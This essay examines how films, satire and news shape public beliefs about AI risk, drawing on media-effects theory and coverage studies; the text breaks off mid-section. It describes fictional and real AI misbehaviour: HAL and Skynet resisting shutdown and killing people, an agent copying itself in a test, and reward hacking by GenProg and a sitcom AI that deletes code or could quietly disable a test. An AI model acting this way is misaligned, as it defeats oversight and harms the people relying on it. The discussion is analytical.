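# How fiction and journalism shape public understanding of AI risk

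## What is being asked and how media can affect beliefs about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that require intelligence when people do them, such as understanding speech or planning a journey. AI risk is the possibility that such systems cause harm, from a wrongly refused benefit to the loss of human control over advanced systems. Many people now use AI daily, but few have seen it do serious damage, and much of what the public sees of the danger comes from films, novels, satire and news reports. People disagree about whether these portrayals are a good guide to the danger and whether they change what anyone believes.

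In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills most of the crew and refuses to let the last astronaut back on board. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used software to score childcare benefit claims for fraud risk, and officials wrongly demanded money back from thousands of parents. Unlike HAL, which talks, plots and has a motive, the Dutch software only produced a number that officials acted on.

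A portrayal of AI in fiction or journalism raises three questions: what it contains, whether it is accurate, and whether it changes beliefs. The answers are independent. Proving that HAL could never exist does not show whether HAL frightened anybody, and a news story that gets every detail of a rare accident right can still leave readers with a wrong idea of how often such accidents happen.

The two machines also differ in kind. The Dutch affair involved automated decision-making, in which software makes decisions with little or no human judgement in each case, whether or not the software learns. HAL is closer to what engineers now call an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running programs or using websites. Wrongful demands for money are an immediate harm, meaning one that AI already causes or could cause now. Other common examples are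 biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The death of one crew falls well short of that, but people who worry about existential risk often have HAL's kind of failure in mind, in which a capable system pursues its task against the wishes of the people in charge of it.

Some critics say the media exaggerate AI risk, and others say they understate it. Both can be right, since film-makers may exaggerate the risk of machines rebelling while news editors neglect the risks of AI used in benefit offices.

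### What each kind of story promises

Novelists and film-makers do not claim that the events they depict happened, but their work may still make a general claim that can be true or false, such as that a machine with a goal will let nothing stand in its way. Satirists exaggerate openly, but their target is meant to be real, so a reader who misses the joke comes away misinformed. Scenario fiction is an invented account of the future written as a report, memo or history. Its writer claims only that the events could follow from the assumptions. Because such documents are normally meant to be factual, a reader who sees an extract without its preface may mistake it for a forecast or even for news.

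News reporters vouch that events happened and that people said the words attributed to them, but not that those people are right. An article about an executive's warning of human extinction can be accurate even if the warning is wrong. Investigative reporters also vouch for evidence they gathered themselves, often against the wishes of the organisation concerned. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, credit such reporters with helping to expose the Dutch benefits affair and the problems of COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend.

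### How a story might change a belief

Agenda-setting is the effect in which the amount of coverage an issue gets influences how important the public thinks it is. When editors give AI some of their limited space, readers notice how often and how prominently it appears, and conclude that it matters. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, by McCombs and Shaw, tested the idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, and coded the political content of nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that served the town. The emphasis that major news items gave to each issue and the emphasis that voters gave to it correlated at .967, where 1 would be a perfect match. This figure compares voters as a group with the media as a group over a handful of issues, and McCombs and Shaw themselves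 wrote that such correlations do not prove the effect.

The theory predicts that if newspapers doubled their coverage of jobs lost to AI, more people would name jobs when asked what worries them about AI. It does not predict whether they would welcome or resent the change. The political scientist Bernard Cohen, whom McCombs and Shaw quote, thought the press often failed at telling people what to think but was "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

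*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent, in order to promote a particular account of a problem, its cause, its moral character or its remedy. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer records. One reporter focuses on the engineer who gave the agent too much access, which leads readers to think the remedy is better training for engineers. Another focuses on the developer's inability to predict what its product would do, which leads readers to think of regulation. Both reporters may have every fact right. The distinctive prediction of framing is that changing the frame, without changing the amount of coverage, will change the cause people name and the remedy they favour.

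Entman's best example of framing is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the safer programme as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but when they described it as one under which 400 would die, 22 per cent did. Framing and agenda-setting have become harder to tell apart since Entman wrote. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how researchers moved from studying the prominence of issues to studying the prominence of particular attributes of an issue, which is close to what Entman meant by a frame.

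Cultivation, which works on a much longer scale, is the hypothesis that long exposure to similar stories gradually moves people's beliefs about the world towards those stories. George Gerbner and his colleagues explain the method in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). Researchers first identify patterns that recur across television as a whole, then ask people questions about the real world and compare the answers of heavy and light viewers with similar backgrounds. The gap between the two groups is called the "cultivation differential". The hypothesis predicts a gap that a single evening's viewing would neither create nor remove. For example, a viewer who has seen hundreds of dramas in which clever machines turn hostile might come to believe that clever machines are hostile, and might be unable to name the film responsible.

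Cultivation theory originally concerned television as a whole. Gerbner and his colleagues were wary of studies that singled out one type of programme, because heavy viewers of one type tend to be heavy viewers of everything. Research on science fiction and AI has to single out one type of content, and newer evidence gives some support for doing so. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, pooled 66 independent samples and found an average effect size of .123, which is small by the usual standards. Effects were larger where researchers had measured exposure to specific content than where they had measured social media use in general.

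Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, which psychologists think lowers resistance to what the story implies. It can happen in ten minutes. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) describes it as a state in which attention, mental imagery and feeling all focus on the story's events. Readers find it harder to recall facts from outside the story, so they argue with it less. The events also begin to resemble personal experience, and readers who sympathize with a character give more weight to that character's beliefs. For example, a viewer absorbed in a film about a household robot that deceives its owner may not ask how the robot came to want anything.

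In Green and Brock's experiments, readers who were more absorbed in a story agreed more with the beliefs it implied, and in one experiment they also spotted fewer false notes in the text. Some of the effect could go the other way, since readers who already agree with a story may become absorbed in it more easily. In the fourth experiment, however, Green and Brock used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and agreement with the story fell too. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. If that holds for AI, whether a story is presented as a novel or a news feature matters less to the audience's beliefs than one would hope. In *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) count news about current events among the stories that can absorb people, but add that personal experience that contradicts a story can disrupt this absorption. Daily users of a clumsy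 chatbot may therefore resist a film about an all-knowing one. The distinctive prediction of transportation is that two people who see the same story, in the same frame, will change by different amounts depending on how absorbed they were.

A story can also affect judgement through memory alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Ease of recall usually tracks real frequency, but other factors also affect it and cause systematic errors. Someone who grew up with robot films can easily recall scenes of an AI system turning on its operators, but may recall no examples of software miscalculating a pension. This effect applies specifically to estimates of probability. It requires neither absorption in a story nor years of viewing, so in principle even a film that the viewer found silly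 could influence those estimates.

The classic evidence concerns causes of death. *Availability*, an online essay from Read the Sequences, recounts a 1978 study in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease and that homicide was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. People may have overestimated homicide because murders get talked about more. The researchers could check these guesses against mortality records. No such records exist for loss of control over an advanced AI system, so nobody can measure the public's error about it in the same way.

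The theory of social amplification of risk concerns a chain of people, while the other theories mostly concern one reader or viewer. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how information about a hazard passes through "stations" such as scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends. Each station drops some signals, strengthens others and sends on a new message. For example, a laboratory might publish a contrived test in which an AI agent tried to copy itself to another computer. If a reporter leaves out that the test was contrived, campaigners circulate the article, and a legislator quotes the campaigners and proposes a rule, the public may take the proposal as proof that the danger is real.

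Unlike the others, this framework predicts effects on people and firms far from the original story. Kasperson and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which in their judgement was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation. The accident led to stricter regulation, a decline in the operation of reactors worldwide and perhaps more suspicion of chemical plants and genetic engineering. They also expect a small accident in an unfamiliar technology to cause more alarm than a train wreck that kills many, because people read it as a sign that nobody understands the system. The same process can also reduce public concern about a risk. Their examples of serious dangers that aroused little public interest were smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt. Errors in automated decision-making could plausibly be another.

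A commentary from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, asks whether amplification means that coverage is out of proportion to the risk or that the risk itself grows. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk and a separate, socially "distorted" one, but a critic who says that the media exaggerate a danger needs some independent measure of it. Auditors can count wrongly refused benefits, whereas for existential risk from AI there are only expert judgements, and the experts disagree.

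### What each kind of evidence can show

Content analysis, the systematic coding and counting of what texts or films contain, can show what the media offer the public but not what the public takes from it. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience, and he criticised coders who add up positive and negative statements as if they all carried equal weight. That method would rate an article as reassuring if it had ten reassuring paragraphs under a headline about killer robots. Counting also cannot establish whether a story is accurate. That requires comparing the story with an independent record, such as an official inquiry or a technical report, and the resulting judgement can be no more reliable than that record.

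Surveys can show that media use and beliefs about AI are associated without showing what causes the association. If people who watch a lot of science fiction fear AI more than people who watch little, the films may have caused the fear, or a third factor such as age may explain both. Reverse causation is also possible, since someone who already worries about AI may choose alarming headlines and films about murderous computers. A later survey would find the same correlation as if the films had caused the worry. Viewing and worry may also reinforce each other. Researchers can interview the same people repeatedly to see whether the viewing came before the worry, but such studies are scarce. A First Look, the website of a communication textbook, lists their absence as a main weakness of cultivation research.

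Gerbner and his colleagues called the question of whether viewing or belief comes first misleading, because people are born into a world with television and tend to watch at set times more than they choose particular programmes. That was a fair reply when a household had a few channels, but it is weak when viewers pick each film from a catalogue. McCombs and Shaw faced a similar problem with newspapers, since editors might have been printing what voters already cared about. They thought this unlikely because other research had found that journalists and audiences differed widely on what makes news. An editor who can see the clicks on every headline can follow the audience more easily than an editor could in 1968.

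Survey experiments avoid the problem of reverse causation by randomly assigning respondents different material before asking them all the same questions. Any difference in the answers beyond chance must then come from the material. These experiments establish short-term effects, usually within minutes of one exposure, among people who might never have chosen that article. Almost any adult recruited today, including those in the comparison group, has already seen dangerous robots on screen, so the experiment measures what one more story adds. A finding of no effect would therefore not count against cultivation theory, which concerns accumulated exposure.

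Some evidence comes from single cases, in which a story appears and soon afterwards a share price falls or a minister changes course. These cases show that influence was possible, but they offer no comparison with what would have happened without the story. For share prices, an event study can partly fill this gap by estimating how far prices moved beyond what the general market would explain, though other news on the same day can still distort the estimate. An official's statement that a film changed his mind is better evidence than timing alone, but even he does not know what he would have decided if he had not seen it.

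## How films, novels and satire depict dangerous AI

Andrew Maynard, who studies how societies deal with new technologies, classed 32 per cent of 169 films about AI as dystopian, meaning that AI helps to make the world substantially worse than the present. His May 2026 article, *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think*, published in his newsletter, Future of Being Human, tests an assumption common among people who complain about AI in films, that it nearly always brings disaster. The films date from 1927 to 2026, come from 31 countries and have AI at the centre of the plot. In 22 per cent of them the future is the present plus AI, and in 12 per cent life improves step by step, a future that Maynard calls "protopia". The dystopian share has fallen over time.

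The 32 per cent of films classed as dystopian do not include some of the darkest, because Maynard used eight categories and put films in which AI defeats, displaces or exterminates humanity in a separate one, "supersession". Supersession and four other categories, including utopia, share the remaining 34 per cent, so the proportion of films with a grim future is somewhere between 32 and 66 per cent. The decline in dystopias would also be weaker evidence that films had become less grim if films about extinction had become more common.

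Maynard acknowledges other weaknesses. He did the coding with Claude Code, an AI programming tool he calls his "not-always-reliable research assistant". He warns that the categories are subjective and that the work is not yet of publishable quality, and it has not been peer reviewed. His analysis also gives a forgotten film the same weight as *The Terminator*. By contrast, *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) examined only films with at least 200,000 votes on the film database IMDb. In that group, the live-action dystopias were associated with pessimistic ideas about technology, but nine films are too few for a meaningful percentage.

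Other counts cover AI characters rather than the future around them. Stat Significant's newsletter article *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used a model trained to analyse more than 24,000 film summaries on Wikipedia. AI characters appeared in nearly 15 per cent of mainstream films of the present decade. They were villains about half the time, a figure that had held steady for seventy years. This is compatible with the falling share of dystopias that Maynard found, because a hero can defeat an AI villain and leave the world much as it was.

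Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, used software to group passages from the synopses of 113 films by vocabulary. The largest group, with 27 per cent of the classified text, featured words such as "shoot", "gun" and "run", and came mainly from the *Terminator* films and others in which AI threatens people. The next largest, with 22 per cent, came mainly from *Star Wars*, where robots fight on the human side. Together, these two groups about combat made up about half of the classified text, though films with longer synopses count for more in these figures.

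National differences are less clear than commentators suggest. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western stories with friendly Japanese ones such as the robot cat Doraemon. Maynard compared films from five countries or regions and found that American films were the least dystopian and that Japanese films were darker. Both could be true if Japanese film-makers tend to put friendly robots in ruined worlds.

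### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works, some of them non-fiction, and found four hopes for AI, each with a fear attached. In their account, the loss of control turns the hope into the fear.

People hope that AI will let them live much longer ("immortality"), but someone who keeps replacing failing body parts may end up more machine than human ("inhumanity"). They hope that machines will free them from work ("ease"), but people whose work machines can do may be left without a job or a purpose ("obsolescence"). They also hope for machines that meet every desire ("gratification"), as when the lonely hero of Spike Jonze's film *Her* falls in love with an operating system, but they fear that people will come to prefer machines' company to each other's ("alienation"). A state may hope that AI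 will give it power over its enemies ("dominance") and then find that the AI turns on it ("uprising").

In all four pairs, the AI is very good at something. No pair has an obvious place for software that works badly, like the program that helped Dutch officials pursue innocent parents. Cave and Dihal based their categories on what writers had imagined, so the gap suggests that writers seldom imagine mediocre AI. It may also reflect how broad the categories are.

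The machines in these stories usually look like people. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, says this is partly because people take themselves as the model of an intelligent being, imagine machines doing human jobs, and need bodies for actors to play in films. Novelists are freer to imagine machines without human bodies. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, humanity worships and depends on a vast system, and disaster comes when it breaks down. The story is unusual because the machine doesn't rebel, and the danger is that people have forgotten how to live without it. Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels feature benevolent Minds that govern a whole society, and Robert Harris's thriller *The Fear Index* features a trading program with no body.

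### Three plots and the argument about loss of control

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI think a capable system with a goal could be dangerous without hating anyone, because it is difficult to write down everything its makers care about. A system can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody designed it to preserve itself. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that cannot fetch coffee if somebody switches it off first. Critics reply that engineers need not build systems that pursue a single goal so relentlessly.

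HAL's behaviour in *2001* fits this argument well. HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna, but the two astronauts who are awake, Bowman and Poole, find nothing wrong with the part. They shut themselves in a small craft, where HAL cannot hear them, to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole and the three hibernating crew members only after this, and tells Bowman that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise.

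The film never fully explains HAL's original error, but Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, explains it in his novel of the same year. HAL's designers had built it to give accurate information without concealment, and the mission's planners then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. HAL cannot obey both instructions while the two men are alive and asking questions, but once the crew is dead, it has nobody left to deceive and the mission can continue.

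An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) explained HAL's actions slightly differently. HAL ranked the mission above the lives of the crew, which the expert called "an error of specification from a software standpoint". Clarke's account is that the planners gave HAL two conflicting orders, whereas the expert's is that they gave it the wrong priorities. In both accounts the fault lies in the instructions, and HAL does not need to feel hatred to act as it does.

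Skynet, the American defence computer in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), has much less of a motive. A soldier from the future explains that it became intelligent, saw all people as a threat and decided within a microsecond to exterminate them. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that the military had handed its strategic defences over to Skynet, which learned very fast and became self-aware. When its operators panicked and tried to switch it off, Skynet fired missiles at Russia, because it expected the Russian counter-attack to destroy its enemies at home. In this version the war begins as resistance to shutdown, much as the killings do in *2001*.

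In *Terminator 2*, Skynet resists shutdown after becoming self-aware, but the researchers' argument does not require self-awareness. A system could resist shutdown without any inner life if it pursued a goal and could predict how shutdown would affect that goal. The argument also does not depend on a single moment of awakening. Developers might see a system's abilities grow from one version to the next and release it anyway.

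The villain of *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) is the Entity, a program with no body that began as an American cyberweapon and escaped its makers' control. It falsifies digital information until nobody can trust what appears on a screen, and it takes over the nuclear arsenals of one country after another. In the previous film, governments competed to own the Entity rather than try to destroy it. That rivalry is the most plausible part of the plot, since a government that fears its rivals will hesitate to give up a powerful system even when it knows the system is dangerous.

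The rest of the plot owes more to the needs of an action film. The Entity has a human henchman and a master plan, and the hero can defeat it by retrieving a key from a wrecked submarine. Stat Significant still found it a boring villain that had only a plan and lacked Hannibal Lecter's charisma. Film-makers who want to be accurate face a similar problem, because audiences expect a villain to have a face and a grudge, and a program that causes harm while pursuing a badly written goal has neither.

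This helps to explain why the three films share an error that was not necessary to their warnings. Each puts the danger in a single named machine, so that the story can end when somebody defeats it. A real developer can run many copies of a model at once and sell access to thousands of firms. A fault in the model would then appear in many places, and there would be no central computer to shut down.

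The films are more accurate about the people. Secrecy creates HAL's conflict. In *Terminator 2*, the engineer whose work leads to Skynet is studying a chip from a destroyed Terminator, and when he asked his employers where they got it, they told him not to ask. In all three stories, the people in charge try to regain control only after giving the machine control of something vital. However, several of the experts Chubb and colleagues interviewed complained that designers, programmers and operators are often invisible in science fiction, which turns the story into a contest between humans and machines. One of them connected this with officials who avoid responsibility for a decision by blaming it on the computer.

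### Satire

Satirists can work without a villain by exaggerating a real property of a technology until an audience with no technical knowledge can see it. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979), a company has given its products personalities, so that doors sigh with pleasure when they open for someone. The joke exaggerates how firms design software to seem delighted to help, which makes the design obvious.

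The television comedy *Silicon Valley* (2014–2019) has a more technical example. Gilfoyle, an engineer at a start-up, lets an AI he built, Son of Anton, remove the bugs from the company's software, and it deletes the software. Gilfoyle guesses that the AI decided this was the most efficient way to get rid of the bugs, and he admits that it is technically correct. The same AI orders an absurd amount of meat when asked to find cheap hamburgers for lunch.

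The joke is that Gilfoyle wants a program that works, but his instruction mentions only bugs, and an empty file has none. Engineers use the terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" for this kind of failure, in which a system satisfies the literal measure of success in a way that defeats the measure's purpose.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes a very similar real case involving GenProg, a program that repaired faulty software by making changes and keeping those that scored well on tests. Researchers gave GenProg a faulty program for sorting lists and tested whether the repaired program's output was in the right order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed the test because it contained nothing out of order.

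The exaggeration in *Silicon Valley* also hides how hard such a failure could be to notice. Gilfoyle and his colleagues see at once that their code has gone. A system that fixed most of the bugs and quietly disabled the test for the last one would be harder to catch, but it would also be less funny. The final episode comes closer to this, because the AI becomes dangerous simply by getting better at the task the founders gave it. They discover that their network, which Son of Anton has been improving, has learned to break the encryption that protects the world's data, and they have to sabotage their own launch in public without telling anyone why.

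No study seems to have measured how audiences understand satire about AI, and the nearest evidence is about political satire. In *The Irony of Satire* (2009), LaMarre, Landreville and Beam asked Americans about Stephen Colbert, a comedian who was then playing a conservative commentator. Liberals and conservatives found him equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think he meant what he said. Viewers of *Silicon Valley* might divide similarly. Someone who worries about AI may see a warning about badly chosen goals, while someone who thinks the worry is silly may see only a stupid machine.

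### The quarrel over the Terminator

In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky recalls that when the Future of Life Institute began talking about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons. She says that people asked to imagine a powerful AI tend to picture a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", whereas real systems have no malevolence. Campaigners have good reason to dislike the Terminator image, because readers who know that such robots don't exist may conclude that the rest of the article is equally fanciful.

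Other critics object that the Terminator draws attention away from harms that AI causes now. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal suggest in *Scary Robots* that people who imagine AI as a robot may worry about armed machines instead of biased algorithms. Many experts in the study by Chubb and colleagues also thought that stories about superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) distract the public from more pressing problems. One said that such scenarios are easy to describe vividly, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk.

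The two complaints sound alike but rest on opposite predictions about readers. Javorsky implies that without the Terminator people would take the dangers of advanced AI more seriously. The experts who complain of distraction expect people would think less about those dangers and more about present harms. Neither Javorsky's recollection nor the interviews can show which prediction is right. The charge of distraction also assumes that the two concerns compete. They do compete for newspaper space, but a frightening film might equally make someone curious about AI in general, including the software at the benefits office.

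Defenders of fiction, including Javorsky despite her trouble with the Terminator, reply that it helps people prepare for danger. "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," she says. The Royal Society agrees that stories can help people picture possible futures and start debates about them, but warns that they can also create false expectations that are hard to overturn.

This defence works best for dangers without a precedent. Nobody can report on a past loss of control over a superintelligent system, so an invented one may be the only example that engineers and the public share. The expert who explained a specification error through HAL used the film in this way. The defence is weaker for wrongful decisions about benefits, because journalists can find the people affected and report what happened to them.

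The defence also depends on which stories people tell. The Future of Life Institute now sponsors competitions for writers, but it seeks hopeful entries. In one prizewinning script, an AI serves every resident of a town equally until a rare murder shakes the community. Such stories may give people something to aim for, which is Javorsky's other purpose, but they are less likely to reveal a danger that everyone has overlooked.

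### Which stories are missing

Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020, in fields from computing to literature, about the stories that dominate discussion of AI and those that nobody tells. The Terminator was the example they mentioned most, followed by HAL. They sorted the familiar stories into two hopeful kinds, in which AI is either a cure for every problem or a sort of magic, and two fearful kinds, in which it either overthrows humanity or threatens a person's job and safety. They felt that almost no stories fell between the hopeful and the fearful.

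The experts most missed stories about ordinary life. One participant pointed out that AI does much of its useful work in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, where neither storytellers nor the public spend much time. Others wanted stories about climate research, care for the elderly or help with housework. The experts also listed discrimination and bias among the missing subjects. Some wanted different characters or different writers. A story could also come from an everyday disagreement, like the one between a participant with very poor eyesight who longed for self-driving cars and a partner who distrusted computers and hated the idea.

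One participant suggested testing any story about AI by replacing the word "AI" with "software" and seeing whether it still makes sense. The Dutch benefits affair passes easily and *The Terminator* fails, which was the participant's point. But the test is biased towards the familiar, because an accurate story about a new kind of software that behaved unlike anything before it would also fail.

As Chubb and colleagues acknowledge, these interviews record what specialists believed about stories. They did not count the stories. The interviewers also asked participants to name the "dominant narratives", which invited them to agree that such narratives exist. Some answers are now out of date. One scientist dismissed both the threat to jobs and the threat to humanity as "absolute nonsense", saying that AI could do only narrow tasks and was not flexible. That was a fair description of most systems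 in 2020, but the chatbots and AI agents that followed can handle a far wider range of work, so a film that seemed to misrepresent the technology in 2020 may now be more accurate.

A project on the website Sci-Fi Interfaces tried to find the gaps more systematically. *What AI Stories Aren't We Telling (That We Should Be)?* (2018) sets out a plan to compare the lessons that films and television series suggest about AI with the concerns that computer scientists consider urgent, and to look for concerns that no story covers. A later part, *Untold AI video*, describes how the project used the comparison to give awards. The project gave a film one point for each lesson that matched a real concern, took away five for each distracting myth, and multiplied the total by the film's score from critics. The five-to-one penalty implies that a misleading story does far more harm than an accurate one does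 good. Many critics of the Terminator share that assumption, but the project built it into the scores without testing it on an audience.

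## What news coverage of AI risk contains

Researchers who study news coverage of AI have to decide what to count and how. Most write down their rules and check whether two people applying them get the same answer. Even so, one team can report that journalists are enthusiastic about AI while another reports that they are wary of it, often because the teams counted different things.

### How researchers count

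*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles for those with at least one term about AI, such as "neural network" or "deepfake", and at least one about risk. It found 7,787, about 2 per cent. Anyone can repeat such a search, but a word list cannot distinguish a warning about AI from an article about an AI company that mentions a financial risk. It would also miss a report about AI wrongly refusing someone a benefit if the reporter wrote "computer system" instead of "AI".

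The researchers then write a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for doubtful cases. For example, they have to decide whether racist abuse from a chatbot counts as discrimination or as unsafe content.

Next, two or more people code the same articles separately and compare their answers. The percentage of matching answers is misleading when a category is rare. Two coders who each put 5 of 100 articles in an "extinction" category, but never the same article, agree on 90 of the 100. Researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha instead, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two coders in the example would score slightly below 0. People who trained together can make the same mistakes, so a high alpha shows only that coders are consistent.

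Reading 40,000 articles by hand is impractical, so many teams now give the codebook to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), a study of news about the disease mpox, includes the instructions its researchers used. The researchers told the model that it was a communication researcher, gave it the definition of one frame, and asked it to read the whole article. The model had to find at least two elements of the frame explicitly present, then give the probability, from 0 to 1, that the article contained the frame.

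Researchers test a model against articles that people have already coded. Precision is the share of the articles the model assigns to a category that actually belong there, and recall is the share of the articles belonging there that the model finds. F1, the usual summary, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Suppose 100 articles mention a certain harm. A model with a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.65 would find 70 of them and wrongly add about 38 others. Its total of 108 would be close to the true count, even though more than a third of those articles didn't mention the harm.

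### Which harms reporters mention

Allaham and colleagues began their global study with links to more than 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only articles from national news outlets that a fact-checking website had rated for political leaning. Paywalls and dead links blocked most of these, leaving 42,853 articles from 27 countries. Using GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, they found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of the articles and summarised each effect in a sentence.

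Of the 16,312 articles, 50.6 per cent mentioned what the team called societal risks, mainly economic harm and the use of AI to deceive people, especially in politics. Legal and rights-related risks, above all privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9 per cent. Cognitive risks, such as relying too heavily on AI or losing human creativity, appeared in 14.2 per cent, and unsafe content, such as AI-made images of child abuse, in 8.3 per cent. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent and environmental risks in 1.9 per cent. One article could count towards several categories.

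Two of the researchers had coded 1,060 of the summaries by hand with exceptionally high agreement (an alpha of 0.97), although they were also revising the categories as they went. GPT-4o reproduced their coding much less well, with an average F1 of 0.60, so the team reported only the six categories in which its recall was at least 0.70. Even so, it put about 15 per cent of the hand-coded summaries in a plainly wrong category. Errors on this scale would not erase a difference as large as that between 51 and 7 per cent, but they might account for small differences, such as existential risks appearing in 9.0 per cent of the European articles and 6.7 per cent of the North American ones.

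In a second study the same year, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 12,385 articles from six countries about AI's negative effects. They used the same news database and period, so the study is not an independent check on the first. They changed the codebook to seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. With these categories, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.90 on 300 hand-coded summaries.

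With the new codebook, 20.0 per cent of American articles fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", about three times the share of North American articles that had mentioned existential risk in the first study. The new category includes loss of control, but also more ordinary weaknesses, such as a chatbot whose safety rules users can easily get round. Environmental harm, which had hardly appeared in the first study, now shared a category with inequality and economic damage. This combined category was the most common in the United States, so someone who read only the second study might overestimate how often American reporters write about AI's energy use.

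### Countries and politics

The second study, by Allaham and colleagues, found clear differences between countries. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned a risk in the three most common categories.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
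| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |

South African and American reporters mentioned economic and environmental harm most often, while reporters in the other four countries most often mentioned deliberate misuse. Allaham and colleagues suggest the South African figure reflects the importance of social justice there, but they say they lack the local expertise to explain such differences. They also read only articles in English, which may not represent Hebrew news in Israel or Hindi news in India.

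Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to identify the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI. The articles came from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and appeared between January 2022 and September 2024. Compared with the other regions, the North American morals were more often cautionary, with keywords such as "greed" and "bias", and less often about progress or cooperation.

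North American news coverage of AI is more negative than coverage elsewhere, but less negative than North American coverage of other subjects. Piper and Pearman estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33 per cent chance of being negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions. For North American articles that were not mainly about AI, the chance was 41 per cent.

When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions fell from 15.1 to 5.0 percentage points. This adjustment may remove too much, since an article can be negative because it warns about AI. The comparison with articles on other subjects is better evidence that general reporting habits explain part of the caution.

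Within the United States, politics affects both how often outlets mention a harm and what they mean by it. In the six-country study, 36.1 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination or toxic content, compared with 24.9 per cent from left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT favoured the left. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against non-white applicants and on a heavily pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. A count of articles about biased AI includes both kinds of story, although the two groups of readers would probably want opposite remedies.

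Right-wing articles mentioned deliberate misuse more often than left-wing ones (43.1 per cent, against 36.2 per cent). The right feared that the government would "make AI woke", while the left feared that extremists would use AI to spread far-right propaganda. Right-wing outlets wrote less about economic and environmental harm (25.7 per cent, against 36.7 per cent on the left). The right-wing figures are based on fewer than 500 articles, so a few busy websites could strongly influence them.

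In the 27-country study, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-wing ones, in 9.1 per cent of their articles about harm compared with 6.8 per cent. In Oceania the right-wing figure reached 23.1 per cent, but it was based on very few articles. Outlets that the fact-checkers rated as least biased mentioned almost every kind of risk less often than outlets at the political extremes.

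### Coverage in 2026

Both studies by Allaham and colleagues end in October 2024. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. A few days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. The only count that covers the reaction seems to be a commercial one by CARMA, a media analysis firm, which examined 3,481 articles published from July to September 2026 by 500 leading outlets in 44 markets.

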